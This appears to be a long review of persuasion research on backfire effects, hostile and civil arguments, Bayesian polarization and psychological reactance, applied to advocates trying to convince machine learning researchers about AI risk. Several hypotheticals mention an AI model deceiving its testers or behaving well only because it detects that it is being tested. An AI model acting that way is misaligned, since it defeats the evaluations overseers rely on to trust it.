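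| Opinion | Message | Change among opponents | Change among supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for stricter gun laws | Evidence that they work | +2 percentage points | +1 percentage point |
| | Evidence that they don't | −3 percentage points | −7 percentage points |
| Preferred hourly minimum wage | Two videos for a raise | +$0.60 | +$1.40 |
| | Two videos against | −$0.70 | −$1.70 |
| Belief that the death penalty reduces crime (1 to 7) | Two reports that it does | +0.62 | +0.24 |
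| | Two reports that it increases crime | −0.40 | −0.72 |

(The comparison groups saw no evidence about gun control, and one item from each side on the other two topics.)

All twelve changes are in the direction of the message. Five are small enough to be chance, including three of the four on gun control, where opinion hardly moved. Across all the outcomes Guess and Coppock measured, 23 of 24 estimates had the expected sign, and the exception was close to zero. They calculated that coin-flipping would produce such a pattern less than once in a thousand tries. That slightly overstates the evidence, because many of the estimates came from the same people and so were not independent. Still, the opponents of each position, the people most likely to show a backfire, did not show one. In the minimum wage and death penalty experiments, the effects were weaker but still present at least ten days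 later.

### Persuasion in parallel

Coppock (2019) generalizes this pattern in *Persuasion in Parallel*, the draft of a book published in 2023. He argues that persuasive information shifts everyone's views in the same direction and by about the same amount. The shift is usually small, around five percentage points or a tenth of a standard deviation, and only a third to a half of it remains after ten days.

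One of his examples is an opinion article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax. Coppock and two colleagues randomly assigned people to read it or not. They ran the experiment with about 1,000 Americans recruited online and again with policy professionals, such as congressional staff, journalists and lawyers. Democrats liked the flat tax much less than Republicans did, and among the professionals the gap was about 2.5 points on a seven-point scale. Yet in both samples, members of each party who had read the article were between half a point and one point more favorable to the tax than those who had not.

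"About the same amount" is a loose description. In the table, videos against a higher minimum wage moved supporters more than twice as far as opponents, and Coppock concedes that exact equality is easy to disprove. Other cases match closely. Reading two reports that the death penalty reduces crime, rather than two that it increases crime, strengthened belief in deterrence by 1.02 points among opponents and 0.96 points among supporters.

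Parallel movement leaves disagreement where it was. If supporters start at an average of *S* and opponents at *O*, and a message moves both groups by δ, the gap afterward is

(*S* + δ) − (*O* + δ) = *S* − *O*

Suppose worried AI researchers rate their concern at 5 on a seven-point scale, skeptical ones rate theirs at 3, and the standard deviation across all of them is 1.5. An article arguing for concern, if it had a typical effect, would move the two camps to 5.15 and 3.15. Ten days later, less than a tenth of a point of the increase would remain. The camps would still be 2 points apart, and an advocate looking for converts would probably find none. If each camp read only articles from its own side, the gap would grow to 2.3 points without any article backfiring, because each would have persuaded its readers.

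Coppock also separates persuasion from how people feel about the persuader. He imagines a progressive whose uncle spends Thanksgiving dinner ranting in favor of a border wall. Her liking for her uncle drops from 90 to 8 out of 100, but her support for other border security measures rises from 20 to 25 because he mentioned some threats she hadn't thought about. Her support for the wall itself falls from 2 to 1. Coppock attributes this small backfire to a group cue, meaning that she now associates the wall with people she considers bigots.

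The numbers are invented. Coppock's book is mostly about information, not group cues or feelings toward the messenger, which limits how much it can reassure advocates. Even if Coppock is right, an angry talk could make AI researchers slightly more concerned about risk while ruining their opinion of the speaker. It could also teach them that the people who worry about AI are unlike them.

### Why corrected facts may change little else

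Nyhan no longer thinks that backfires explain why false beliefs last. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he describes them as "extremely rare in practice" and complains that journalists took his 2010 results to mean that corrections in general make things worse. He thinks false beliefs last because the effects of most corrections fade quickly and because politicians and media that people trust keep contradicting them. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level. Corrections also often miss the people who need them. Among Americans who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website before the 2016 election, only 3% also read the fact-check.

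Something similar could happen to an AI researcher who hears a good talk on risk and then goes back to a lab where the people he most respects think the subject is silly. A month later he may be as skeptical as ever. The advocate who gave the talk might conclude that it made him more skeptical, when in fact it persuaded him for a week and then the effect wore off.

Even a lasting correction may not change the attitudes that seem to depend on the corrected belief. In *Processing political misinformation*, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017) asked 1,776 Americans in November 2015 to rate their belief in true and false statements Donald Trump had made during his campaign. Trump's supporters believed the false statements less after learning they were false, but were no less inclined to vote for him. Wood and Porter likewise told Poynter that people who received corrections had the same policy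 preferences as people who did not.

Nyhan notes that people can accept a fact and then interpret it to suit their politics, for instance by changing whom they blame for it. A machine learning researcher could similarly accept that a model deceived its testers but see this as an ordinary engineering problem. That would disappoint the advocate who presented the evidence, but the researcher would have moved toward the advocate's view of the facts. Policy opinions did shift in the minimum wage and flat tax experiments, perhaps because those messages argued for a policy directly instead of leaving people to infer it from a fact.

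### What the replications leave open

Most of the evidence against backfires concerns claims with a known answer, such as whether Iraq had weapons stockpiles. Whether AI will escape human control is not yet known. People may find it easier to resist a forecast than an official report, as Kunda's theory of motivated reasoning would predict. The experiments on policy arguments provide some of the missing evidence on questions without a known answer.

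The sources were also unusually inoffensive. According to Flynn and Li's summary for the Institute for Public Relations, Wood and Porter's corrections cited a neutral government source. AI researchers, by contrast, often hear about risk from competitors or from people who want their laboratories closed. Guess and Coppock themselves suspected that evidence might push people apart in settings where the two sides routinely insult each other, but left such settings to later research.

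Nearly all the participants were members of the public with no professional stake in the issue. Flynn and Li take the results to support the idea that most people avoid the mental effort of arguing against a correction, but experts need much less effort to argue against a claim about their own field. The policy professionals in the flat tax experiment are the closest to an expert sample. They responded much as other people did, though few of them would have had to change careers if the flat tax turned out to be a good idea.

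Finally, participants usually received a message once, and experimenters followed them for a few weeks at most. AI researchers have heard about risk for years, through talks, open letters and arguments on social media. Repetition might build on the small initial effects, or it might annoy people who have already made up their minds, and one-off experiments can't show which.

A typical message probably has a small positive effect even on people who disagree with it. These gaps make it less certain that this holds for AI researchers, but none of them is evidence that outreach backfires.

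Newer work has not changed this conclusion. *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026), a blog review from The Logic of Science, points out that even the studies that reported backfires found them only in certain groups and on certain topics. *Seeing the same evidence differently* (2026) examines whether moral conviction affects the tendency to judge experts by their support for one's existing policy views. That tendency is biased assimilation, which was never in much doubt. It does not imply a backfire, because people can think poorly of evidence and still move toward it. The small 2026 fact-checking experiment described earlier did report backfires, but it had too few participants to outweigh the larger studies.

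## Conditions under which arguments have hardened opinion

Backfires are rare in experiments, but a few large, careful studies have found them, including one that used hostile messages and another that used a few polite sentences about economics. A listener can also have good reasons for moving away from the position an argument supports.

### Hostile attacks on strongly held views

In most persuasion experiments the experimenter picks the topic, and many participants may not care much about it. In *Confronting Core Issues*, Velez and Liu (2024) instead asked each participant to write a sentence about a political issue they cared deeply about and where they stood on it. The language model GPT-3 then wrote arguments about that position. Participants' answers covered 66 topics. In the second of the five experiments, 76% of participants said they had held their view for more than four years.

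The first two experiments used mild, one-sentence arguments. Some people read four arguments for their own position, some read four against it, and some read two of each. Participants resisted the unwelcome arguments. In the first experiment, they disparaged the arguments in 9% of their written responses when the arguments supported their position and in 25% when the arguments opposed it. But positions did not harden on average, even among participants who had been told not to worry about accuracy, and in a few comparisons people became slightly less certain. Because these participants did think up objections, the result fits poorly with the theory that doing so strengthens people's views.

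In the third experiment, GPT-3 wrote a passionate but civil paragraph in the voice of someone who strongly disagreed with the participant. People who read this rebuttal agreed less with their own stated position than people who read an unrelated text. The difference was 0.51 points on a seven-point scale, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Their certainty did not change. People who knew more about politics moved further than people who knew less, contrary to what Taber and Lodge's work would suggest, though the difference was only just significant. Most participants began at the top of the scale, so a ceiling effect may have made the 0.51 somewhat too large.

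Velez and Liu therefore developed two measures that left more room for scores to rise. Attitude defense is a person's willingness to defend the position in settings such as a public interview or a campus speech. Attitude extremity is a person's willingness to make sacrifices for it. In the fourth experiment, they also told the model to write an emotionally charged paragraph directly attacking the participant's stated view. A participant who wanted free public universities read that the idea was "absolutely absurd" and that it was time to stop expecting handouts.

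The hostile paragraphs raised both measures. But the civil result came from a different sample and question, so the third and fourth experiments can't be compared directly. The fifth experiment tested both styles on one sample. The table shows each style's effect compared with an unrelated text.

| Message | Attitude defense | Attitude extremity |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile, fourth experiment (2,017 people) | +0.19 | +0.18 |
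| Hostile, fifth experiment (1,922 people in all) | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Civil, fifth experiment | −0.22 | +0.09 |

(The −0.02 and the +0.09 are small enough to be chance.)

The rise in extremity is the firmest result, since it appeared twice at nearly the same size. The rise in defense did not replicate, though the margins of error are wide enough that 0.19 and −0.02 could be estimates of the same effect. Their average, weighted toward the more precise estimate, is about 0.11, which is barely distinguishable from zero.

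Velez and Liu describe the hostile arguments as "uniquely polarizing", but they compared hostile and civil arguments only with the unrelated text, not with each other. Going by the table, the hostile group scored 0.20 points higher than the civil group on defense and 0.11 points higher on extremity. If the groups were about equal in size, the margins of error are roughly 0.18 and 0.14. On defense, hostility probably removed the softening that a civil argument would have produced. On extremity, hostile arguments hardened people compared with the unrelated text, but were not clearly worse than civil ones.

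It's also uncertain why hostility had this effect. Velez and Liu suggest that people may answer aggression in kind. The hostile paragraphs may instead have contained less argument, because the model filled them with scorn, and the experiments did not hold the content constant. The two new measures also cover only how far participants would go for their position, not whether they think it is correct. An AI researcher insulted in this way might become more willing to speak against AI safety advocates at a conference without changing his view of the danger.

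### Conversation without judgment

Kalla and Broockman (2019) tested the opposite approach in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. They worked with community organizations in Tennessee and California whose canvassers talked to voters on their doorsteps about unauthorized immigrants before the 2018 elections. The canvassers reached 2,374 people, whom the experimenters had randomly assigned to one of three conversations.

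In the full version, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion and listened without criticizing anything hostile the voter said. They told stories about immigrants they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked the voter to describe a time when someone had shown them compassion. They corrected misconceptions and argued for their side only after this exchange. The abbreviated version kept the corrections and arguments but dropped the exchange of stories. The third conversation was about something else.

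The full version shifted attitudes toward immigrants by 0.08 standard deviations, averaged over surveys that ran until about four and a half months afterward. That would move the average voter from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The figure includes people who opened the door and then declined to talk. Among those who gave an opinion, the estimate is 0.12. The abbreviated version had an effect of 0.02, which could easily be chance. The arguments alone did not make anyone's views detectably worse.

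The experiment can't show whether being nice made the difference, although it is often taken as evidence that it did. The abbreviated conversations lacked both the stories and the non-judgmental listening that went with them, and they lasted about 5 minutes instead of 11. In a second experiment, on attitudes toward transgender people, canvassers who only showed voters other people's stories on video did as well as canvassers who also swapped stories of their own. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, later separated three uses of stories and attributed the effect to "perspective-getting", or hearing about someone else's experience. This suggests that the stories mattered, but leaves open how much the non-judgmental listening added.

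Advocates should be careful about borrowing the method. A story about compassion clearly bears on how to treat immigrants, but hardly at all on whether a developer can keep control of a very capable model. Asking researchers what they think and hearing them out transfers more easily, though it is unknown whether this would work without the rest of the method.

### A month of opposing tweets

Velez and Liu's experiments presented participants with one paragraph, while Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tested a month of exposure in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, and offered a random portion of them $11 to follow an automated account. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media and nonprofits on the other side. Participants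 did not know in advance what it would retweet.

Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points (about 0.11 standard deviations) more conservative on a seven-point scale than Republicans who did not. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change.

Bail and colleagues also report that the effect on Republicans grew with the attention they paid, up to 0.60 points for those who could answer every question about the tweets. This increase follows from the method, so it doesn't establish a dose-response relationship. The method assumes that the offer affected only people who met a given standard of attention, and so attributes the whole effect to them. As the standard gets stricter, the same total is divided among fewer people (53 at the strictest), and the estimate per person has to rise. The 0.12 is therefore the better figure to use.

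That number also has several limits. The participants were committed partisans who used Twitter often and were paid to read messages they would normally have skipped. The messages came from prominent people, whose views tend to be more extreme than those of ordinary voters, and some Republicans may have been reacting against elites in general. Bail and colleagues could not identify the mechanism or rule out that more political content of any kind would have had the same effect.

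A much larger experiment on Facebook raises doubts about how far the result generalizes. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that, during the 2020 election, researchers cut the content 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. These users saw more from the other side, but this had no measurable effect on eight attitude measures, including how extreme their ideology was. The change also reduced the uncivil language they saw, so the two experiments may differ in tone as well as platform. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with another Facebook experiment, in which two months of news from opposing outlets made people dislike the other party less.

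AI researchers who use social media are in a position somewhat like the Republicans', since they see a stream of messages from prominent people they disagree with. But the researchers are not paid $11 to see these messages, and they can mute them.

### Facts that bring old worries to mind

Hostility can't explain every case. In *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?*, Alfaro, Chen and Chor (2026) found a backfire after very mild messages. In surveys of about 18,000 Americans between 2018 and 2022, randomly chosen respondents read three or four plain sentences summarizing economic evidence, with a graph. One version described how imports from China had hurt manufacturing workers. The other three gave evidence for trade: that imports had helped shift the economy toward services and so increased total jobs, that imports had come with lower prices, or that recent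 tariffs had raised prices. A control group read nothing. Everyone then answered questions about trade policy.

All four messages made people more protectionist. The table shows the shift in standard deviations, separately for people who spent less than the median time on the text and people who spent more.

| Message | Everyone | Quick readers | Slow readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade hurts jobs | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
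| Trade helps jobs | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Trade lowers prices | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Tariffs raise prices | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

(For slow readers, the effects of "trade helps jobs" and "tariffs raise prices" could be chance.)

These effects are small but can be visible in a poll. Reading that imports had lowered prices raised support for import limits by 5.5 percentage points.

Alfaro and colleagues think the text reminded people of worries they already had about American jobs and about China. Quick readers went with whatever came to mind first. Slow readers were more partisan. Republicans, whose party had turned against free trade, became more protectionist after reading about its benefits, while Democrats did not. In the 2021 and 2022 surveys, respondents who had chosen import limits as a top priority rated possible reasons for the choice. Competition for jobs and imports from China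 scored highest, even among control group members, who had read nothing to remind them of either. Among people who had read about the benefits of trade, not being persuaded was among the lowest-rated reasons. Removing the word "China" from the text made little difference. Misreading doesn't seem to be the cause, since the backfire also appeared among people who correctly remembered whether the text was about jobs or prices.

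The effect is better established than the explanation. It was similar across the survey rounds despite a trade war and a pandemic, but the explanation changed between versions of the paper. Alfaro, Chen and Chor (2023), an earlier version, explained it mainly by Republicans defending their party's position, and the later version adds the quick readers. The evidence about quick readers is weaker than the rest because people chose how long to read. Those who read fast were younger and less partisan, among other differences, and they could only be compared with the whole control group, which had no text to read. Statistical adjustments help with this but can't fully fix it.

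If mentioning trade is enough to call up worries about it, a neutral paragraph about the history of container ships might also have made people more protectionist. The control group read nothing, so the surveys cannot separate the effect of the good news from the effect of raising the subject. The difference matters for outreach. If a message about AI risk reminds a researcher of clumsy regulation he fears, or of past predictions he thinks were silly, addressing that concern directly might help more than polishing the argument.

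### Learning from a weak argument

Someone who reads that imports lowered prices could also reason that American competitors must have lost business, and so become more protectionist without being biased. Alfaro and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the reaction, because it doesn't explain why Republicans and Democrats reacted differently. But people with different background beliefs can draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) used Bayesian networks, diagrams of how hypotheses and evidence depend on one another, to work out when this can happen. They also ran an experiment in which people's beliefs tended to move in the directions the theory predicted.

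Imagine two researchers who learn that a model behaved perfectly in 10,000 safety tests. One thinks models cannot tell when they are being tested, and is reassured. The other thinks they can, and also thinks that an ordinary well-meaning model would have slipped up a few times. To her, the perfect record looks like a model on its best behavior, and she becomes more worried. Both are reasoning correctly from what they already believed. (One of them is wrong about models, but that's a separate problem.)

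In a simpler case, a poor argument can backfire with a single listener. *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) gives a Bayesian account of faint praise. Learning that a student is polite and punctual should, if anything, raise one's opinion of him. But if his teacher mentions nothing else in a reference for a mathematics course, the reader infers from the omission that the teacher had nothing better to offer, and thinks less of the student.

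The same inference applies to advocates. Suppose a machine learning researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. She meets an advocate and assumes that he will use the best argument available. If the risk is real, good arguments for it probably exist, and she thinks there is only a 0.4 probability that the best one will sound weak. If it isn't real, she puts the probability of hearing a weak argument at 0.9. The argument turns out to be weak. By Bayes' rule, her new estimate is

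P(real | weak) = (0.10 × 0.4) / (0.10 × 0.4 + 0.90 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.85 ≈ 4.7%

The advocate's argument for the risk cut the researcher's estimate of it by more than half, although he was polite and she had no wish to reach any particular conclusion. An experimenter who compared her with a researcher who had not heard it would correctly record a backfire.

But she could not have expected this in advance. On the same assumptions, a strong argument has a probability of 0.6 if the risk is real and 0.1 if it isn't, and hearing one would raise her estimate to 40%. She expects a weak argument 85% of the time and a strong one 15% of the time, so her estimate afterwards would average 0.85 × 4.7% + 0.15 × 40%, which is the 10% she started with. Most conversations would therefore lower her estimate a little, and a few would raise it a lot. If her assumptions are accurate, arguing with many researchers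 like her does no harm on average, even though an advocate who tallied individual reactions would count more decreases than increases.

How far her estimate drops depends on how well she thinks the advocate knows the arguments. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that he doesn't know the best ones, in which case he would give a weak argument with probability 0.9 whether or not the risk is real. The probability of a weak argument if the risk is real is now 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65, and her estimate falls only to about 7.4%. If she is certain that he doesn't know the best arguments, it stays at 10%. A bad argument therefore lowers her estimate more when it comes from a famous and well-informed advocate than when it comes from an obvious amateur. This should concern advocates who save their careful case for papers and use a simplified one in public, because researchers in the audience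 may assume they have just heard the careful case.

If someone else later gives her a strong argument, she should realize that a better case existed and that the first advocate failed to make it. She then no longer has a reason to mark the risk down, and she should end up at about 40%, the same as if she had never heard the weak argument. The weak argument does lasting harm only if she stops listening before she hears the strong one. Byrnes described this danger, and it can arise even if nobody insults her.

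An experiment could separate this inference from motivated reasoning. All the researchers would read the same weak argument. Half would be told that leading advocates consider it their best, and the other half that it was drawn at random from a long list. If researchers are making the inference, concern should fall mainly in the first group. If they are defending a view they want to keep, concern should fall in both groups, and the label should matter much less.

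## Psychological reactance and resistance to being told what to do

An advocate can give a researcher a good argument and still annoy her by ordering her to act on it. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that this happens because people who feel that someone is taking a choice away from them become motivated to take it back. Experiments since then show fairly clearly that commands irritate people and make messages somewhat less persuasive. There is much weaker evidence that commands make people believe or do the opposite.

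### Brehm's theory

Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, describe the theory as a sequence of four steps.

Reactance requires a freedom, meaning that the person knows an option exists and feels able to take it. A researcher who picks her own projects has the freedom to keep training large models. An engineer whose manager assigns his work may not have that freedom, so telling him to change topics threatens little.

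The next step is a threat, which is anything that makes the freedom harder to exercise. It can be a ban, which removes the option altogether, or an attempt at persuasion, which only adds pressure. A favor can also be a threat if it makes someone feel obliged to return it. More severe threats and more obvious attempts to persuade arouse more reactance. People can also react when they see someone else lose a freedom, though more slowly. Brehm expected a stronger reaction when no other option would meet the same need, but few experiments have tested this.

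A threat to a person's freedom to do something arouses reactance, and she then tries to restore that freedom. She can do so directly by doing what she was told not to do, which is called the boomerang effect. She can also watch or encourage others who defy the demand, or disparage whoever made it (source derogation), which are indirect ways of restoring the freedom. The forbidden option also tends to become more attractive. If every attempt to restore the freedom fails, she may give up and stop feeling reactance.

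If an advocate tells a researcher that she must stop training large models, the researcher might plan a bigger training run, share a colleague's mocking reply, or decide that the advocate is a crank. All three reactions fit reactance theory, but only the first is a boomerang effect, in which someone does more of what they were told to stop. Sharing the mocking reply might even make her less likely to plan the bigger run, since she has already asserted her independence. Angry reactions to outreach can therefore be signs of reactance without showing that anyone has become more committed to the work.

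### Measuring reactance

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance directly, so early experimenters inferred it from boomerang effects and the appeal of forbidden options. This made the theory hard to test, because the behavior that reactance was supposed to explain was also the evidence for it.

In 2005, James Dillard and Lijiang Shen compared four models of reactance: as negative thoughts, as anger, as both acting separately, and as a single state in which the two are intertwined. The intertwined model fitted their data best, and most researchers now use it. In this model, forceful wording makes people perceive a threat, which provokes anger and negative thoughts, and these make the message less persuasive.

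Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues (2021) measured reactance with typical questions in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*. Participants rated how irritated, annoyed, aggravated and angry a message made them feel, and whether their thoughts while watching it were mostly unfavorable. (Other experimenters ask people to write down their thoughts and count the critical ones.) Separate statements, such as "The message tried to make a decision for me," measured the perceived threat.

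The questions about threat matter because people also get angry and think of objections for other reasons. *Testing a Dual Path Framework of the Boomerang Effect* (Zhao, 2017) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which the quality of the arguments for banning cellphones in class affected reactance scores. A machine learning researcher who sits through a talk full of technical mistakes may be irritated and write down six objections without feeling that anyone has told her what to do. She would have a high reactance score even though politer wording would not have helped.

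Reactance can be a passing state, but some psychologists also treat it as a trait, a lasting tendency to see situations as threats to one's freedom. The usual trait questionnaire asks whether people agree with statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me." In one experiment that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory aroused more reactance than one calling it voluntary, but only among people who scored high on the trait. Critics suspect that such questionnaires partly measure a general tendency toward negative feelings. A researcher's anger at a particular open letter is a passing state and doesn't show that she generally resists advice.

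### The cost of forceful wording

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (Li and Shi, 2026) combined 33 studies from 28 articles. Compared with milder language, freedom-threatening language correlated .21 with anger and .17 with negative thoughts. Anger in turn correlated −.23 with persuasion, and negative thoughts −.18. Stressing the benefits of compliance rather than the costs of refusal made no detectable difference to reactance. Hong Kong Baptist University's press release, *Ditch the directives*, adds that forceful language aroused more reactance in plain text than in richer formats such as video, and more when it concerned habitual behavior.

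Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 health studies with 10,658 participants and found broadly the same chain. Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, reports that the link between reactance and persuasion was consistent but fairly weak, and that results varied widely between experiments. The number of threatening features in a message, such as imperatives and exclamation points, did not predict how strongly people reacted. The two meta-analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

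Multiplying the correlations gives a rough idea of how much forceful wording reduces persuasion by making people angry:

.21 × (−.23) ≈ −.048

If half the participants read each version, a correlation of −.048 corresponds to a difference of about −0.10 standard deviations. The average reader of the forceful version would be less persuaded than about 54% of those who read the mild one. Coppock estimates that persuasive messages typically shift opinion by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Anger at the wording could therefore roughly cancel the effect of an average message.

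The same calculation for negative thoughts gives .17 × (−.18) ≈ −.031. The two paths add up to −.079, or about −0.16 standard deviations, which would give an average message a very slight boomerang effect. But anger and negative thoughts usually occur together, so the sum counts part of the effect twice.

The most doubtful assumption behind these products is that anger causes the loss of persuasion. Experimenters can randomly assign the wording but not the anger. Someone who already dislikes the advice is likely to be angrier and to agree less, which would make the correlation of −.23 overstate the effect of anger. Unreliable questions have the opposite effect, because they make correlations look weaker than they are. The calculation also assumes that the correlation would be the same among people who all read the same wording, that the relationships are linear, and that one average can describe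 very different experiments.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the product covers only one path by which forceful wording can affect readers. Such wording may also make a message clearer, as Rosenberg and colleagues note, or convince readers that the advocate thinks the matter is urgent. The total effect could be better or worse than −0.10.

### Weaker persuasion or a boomerang

Most reactance experiments compare a forceful message with a mild one, so they can't show whether the forceful message pushed people away from the position it argued for. In *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025), 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated against COVID-19 saw a tweet that appeared to come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One version read "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!" The other asked readers to "please choose" to get one. The forceful version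 raised perceived threat from 3.09 to 3.97 on a seven-point scale. In the statistical model, this threat and the reactance that followed lowered attitudes toward the vaccine by an estimated 0.24 points.

Everyone in the experiment read a tweet urging vaccination, so the results cannot show whether the forceful tweet backfired or only helped less than the polite one. Suppose the polite group averaged 6.1 and the forceful group 5.9. The forceful tweet helped if people who read nothing would have averaged 5.7, but it backfired if they would have averaged 6.0. For the same reason, the press release on Li and Shi's work goes too far when it describes bossy language as "driving audiences to do the exact opposite of what is requested."

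A few experiments did include people who received no message. Zhao describes one from 1992 by Wright and colleagues, in which female students chose between two men after reading about both. Of the students told they had no choice but to pick the man who looked better on several counts, only 14% picked him, compared with 56% of those told nothing of the kind. This is a clear and large boomerang. However, the students lost nothing by defying the order, and with only two options, anyone who wanted to resist had to pick the other man. Zhao points out that a scale with more positions makes a boomerang less likely, since people can resist by keeping their original position.

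*A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) randomly assigned 25,718 people in 89 countries to read a forceful, shaming message about keeping their distance from others, a message that supported their choice, or no message. The experiment ran from April to September 2020. The forceful message did not make people more defiant than reading no message, with average defiance at 2.79 in both groups. It lowered intentions to keep distance over the following week by 0.06 points, less than the team had decided in advance to count as meaningful. But it did make people more likely to say they were keeping their distance out of guilt or to avoid disapproval, motives the team regards as less durable.

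By then most participants had spent months hearing what they must do, so even those who read nothing in the experiment were familiar with the subject. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one more forceful message. The first such message a person hears could have a different effect. The effect of an additional message may be more relevant to machine learning researchers who have followed the public argument about AI risk, because they are in a similar position.

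Zhao's own experiment used 458 participants and two issues, the legal ages for drinking and for marriage. The messages varied in forcefulness and argument quality, and a control group read no message. Forceful wording did not produce a boomerang among people who already agreed with a message. Among those who disagreed, Zhao found boomerangs in people who read weak arguments and in people with strong prior beliefs. Zhao attributed the effect of weak arguments mainly to counterarguing rather than anger.

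These boomerangs may not be real. Zhao grouped message readers by their earlier opinions, but apparently compared them with a control group that included both supporters and opponents. If so, opponents who ignored the message would still be more opposed than the control group's average, and the message would seem to have made them more opposed. Zhao and Fink (2020), in *Proattitudinal versus counterattitudinal messages*, report a boomerang in a sample of the same size, probably the same people, but attribute it to reactance. The two accounts overlap, because the standard reactance measure includes negative thoughts, such as counterarguments.

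People can also feel mild reactance to advice and still think it is right. Hachaturyan and colleagues showed each of 4,013 British adults a cartoon about sunscreen, earthquakes or eating less sugar. On a five-point scale, reactance averaged about 2.0 for sugar, 1.8 for sunscreen and 1.6 for earthquakes. Yet agreement with the sugar cartoon's advice averaged about 4.2 out of 5. Participants answered these questions about the cartoon they had seen, so the trial doesn't show whether the sugar cartoon changed anyone's mind about sugar.

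### Wording that leaves the choice open

The simplest remedy is to tell people that they may refuse. In 2013 the communication researcher Christopher Carpenter combined 42 studies of requests that ended with words such as "but you are free to refuse", and found that adding these words raised compliance in most settings. The technique worked less well when people did not have to decide at once. This seriously limits its use in outreach, because a researcher may take months to decide whether to change topics or leave a company.

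A closing line can have the same effect in a longer message. Rosenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which a sentence such as "The choice is yours" made health appeals less threatening. But these lines help mainly after forceful wording. After a mild message they can be useless or even counterproductive, perhaps because they draw attention to pressure the reader had not noticed. An advocate who has written a balanced technical paper probably gains nothing by adding that readers are free to disagree.

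The effect of giving reasons is harder to evaluate because experimenters usually combine it with other changes. In the global experiment, the supportive message explained why distancing mattered, acknowledged that it was difficult and left people some choice in how to respond. Defiance averaged 2.54 among people who received it, compared with 2.79 in the other two groups, but intentions to keep a distance did not differ meaningfully. The experiment can't show which part of the message reduced defiance.

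Offering several ways to comply may also help. Messages about preventing skin cancer aroused less reactance when they suggested sunscreen or protective clothing than when they suggested only one of these. In *Rebels for a Reason*, Schumpe and Leander (2025) recommend offering a substitute that serves the same goal as the unwanted behavior. A researcher who trains large models because she enjoys hard problems and wants her peers' respect might respond better to an offer of an equally hard and respected safety project than to a request to stop. Schumpe and colleagues have some evidence for this from a distant field. Thrill-seekers became less willing to support political violence when they learned of a peaceful but exciting way to pursue their cause.

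Humor and advance warnings are popular ways to soften a message, but they are less dependable. The CDC tweet experiment also tested a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child need not worry about what is in the vaccine. People who found it funny were slightly less reactant, but the joke also raised reactance by another route, and that increase was about twice as large as the reduction. Warning people that a message might annoy them has also had mixed results. Rosenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which it reduced reactance, but in *The Following Message Might Make You Mad* (2011) the warning itself increased it.

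A picture can make a carefully worded message seem threatening. Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025), in *When Visual Communication Backfires*, showed Swiss adults posters about cutting carbon emissions. The same text seemed more threatening beside an angry face than a happy one, and beside a person photographed from below than one photographed at eye level.

### An unwelcome fact, a colleague's request and a ban

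Reactance theory has trouble explaining resistance to facts, because facts do not tell anyone what to do. A researcher who learns that a model deceived its testers is still free to keep building models. But *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* counts the freedom to hold an attitude and the freedom not to commit to any position among the freedoms at stake. If these count, every persuasive message threatens some freedom, and reactance could explain any resistance. The theory is more useful if "reactance" covers only cases where people feel pressured, which experimenters can check by asking them.

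In climate research, some experiments found that telling people how many climate scientists agree on human-caused warming aroused reactance among conservatives, although other researchers dispute this. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, combined 20 controlled experiments with 19,200 Americans. The messages increased concern about the climate by 0.09 standard deviations overall and by 0.06 among conservatives, though the margin of error for conservatives just reached zero. An average can hide situations where the messages did harm, but conservatives, the audience most likely to resent the messages, did not become less concerned overall.

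A clear recommendation may not be a threat. In *An explication of the reactance processing model*, 550 college students read messages about exercise and sunscreen. Vivid language and language that threatened their freedom to choose both raised reactance, but explicit language apparently did not. Advocates may be able to state an unwelcome conclusion plainly without provoking reactance, as long as they don't tell readers they have no right to reject it.

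The theory supports conflicting predictions about a request from a trusted colleague. People tend to find similar sources, such as peers, less threatening than authorities, but a colleague can also create a sense of obligation, which threatens freedom too. When Bengio asked researchers he had trained to leave the leading companies, he was both a familiar teacher and a famous authority, and his former students may feel that they owe him something. Students who felt pressured would find it hard to restore their sense of freedom by dismissing a respected teacher as a fool, and might avoid the subject with him instead. The evidence that authority matters is uneven. In the sugar trial, a doctor narrating the cartoon aroused no more reactance than a child did.

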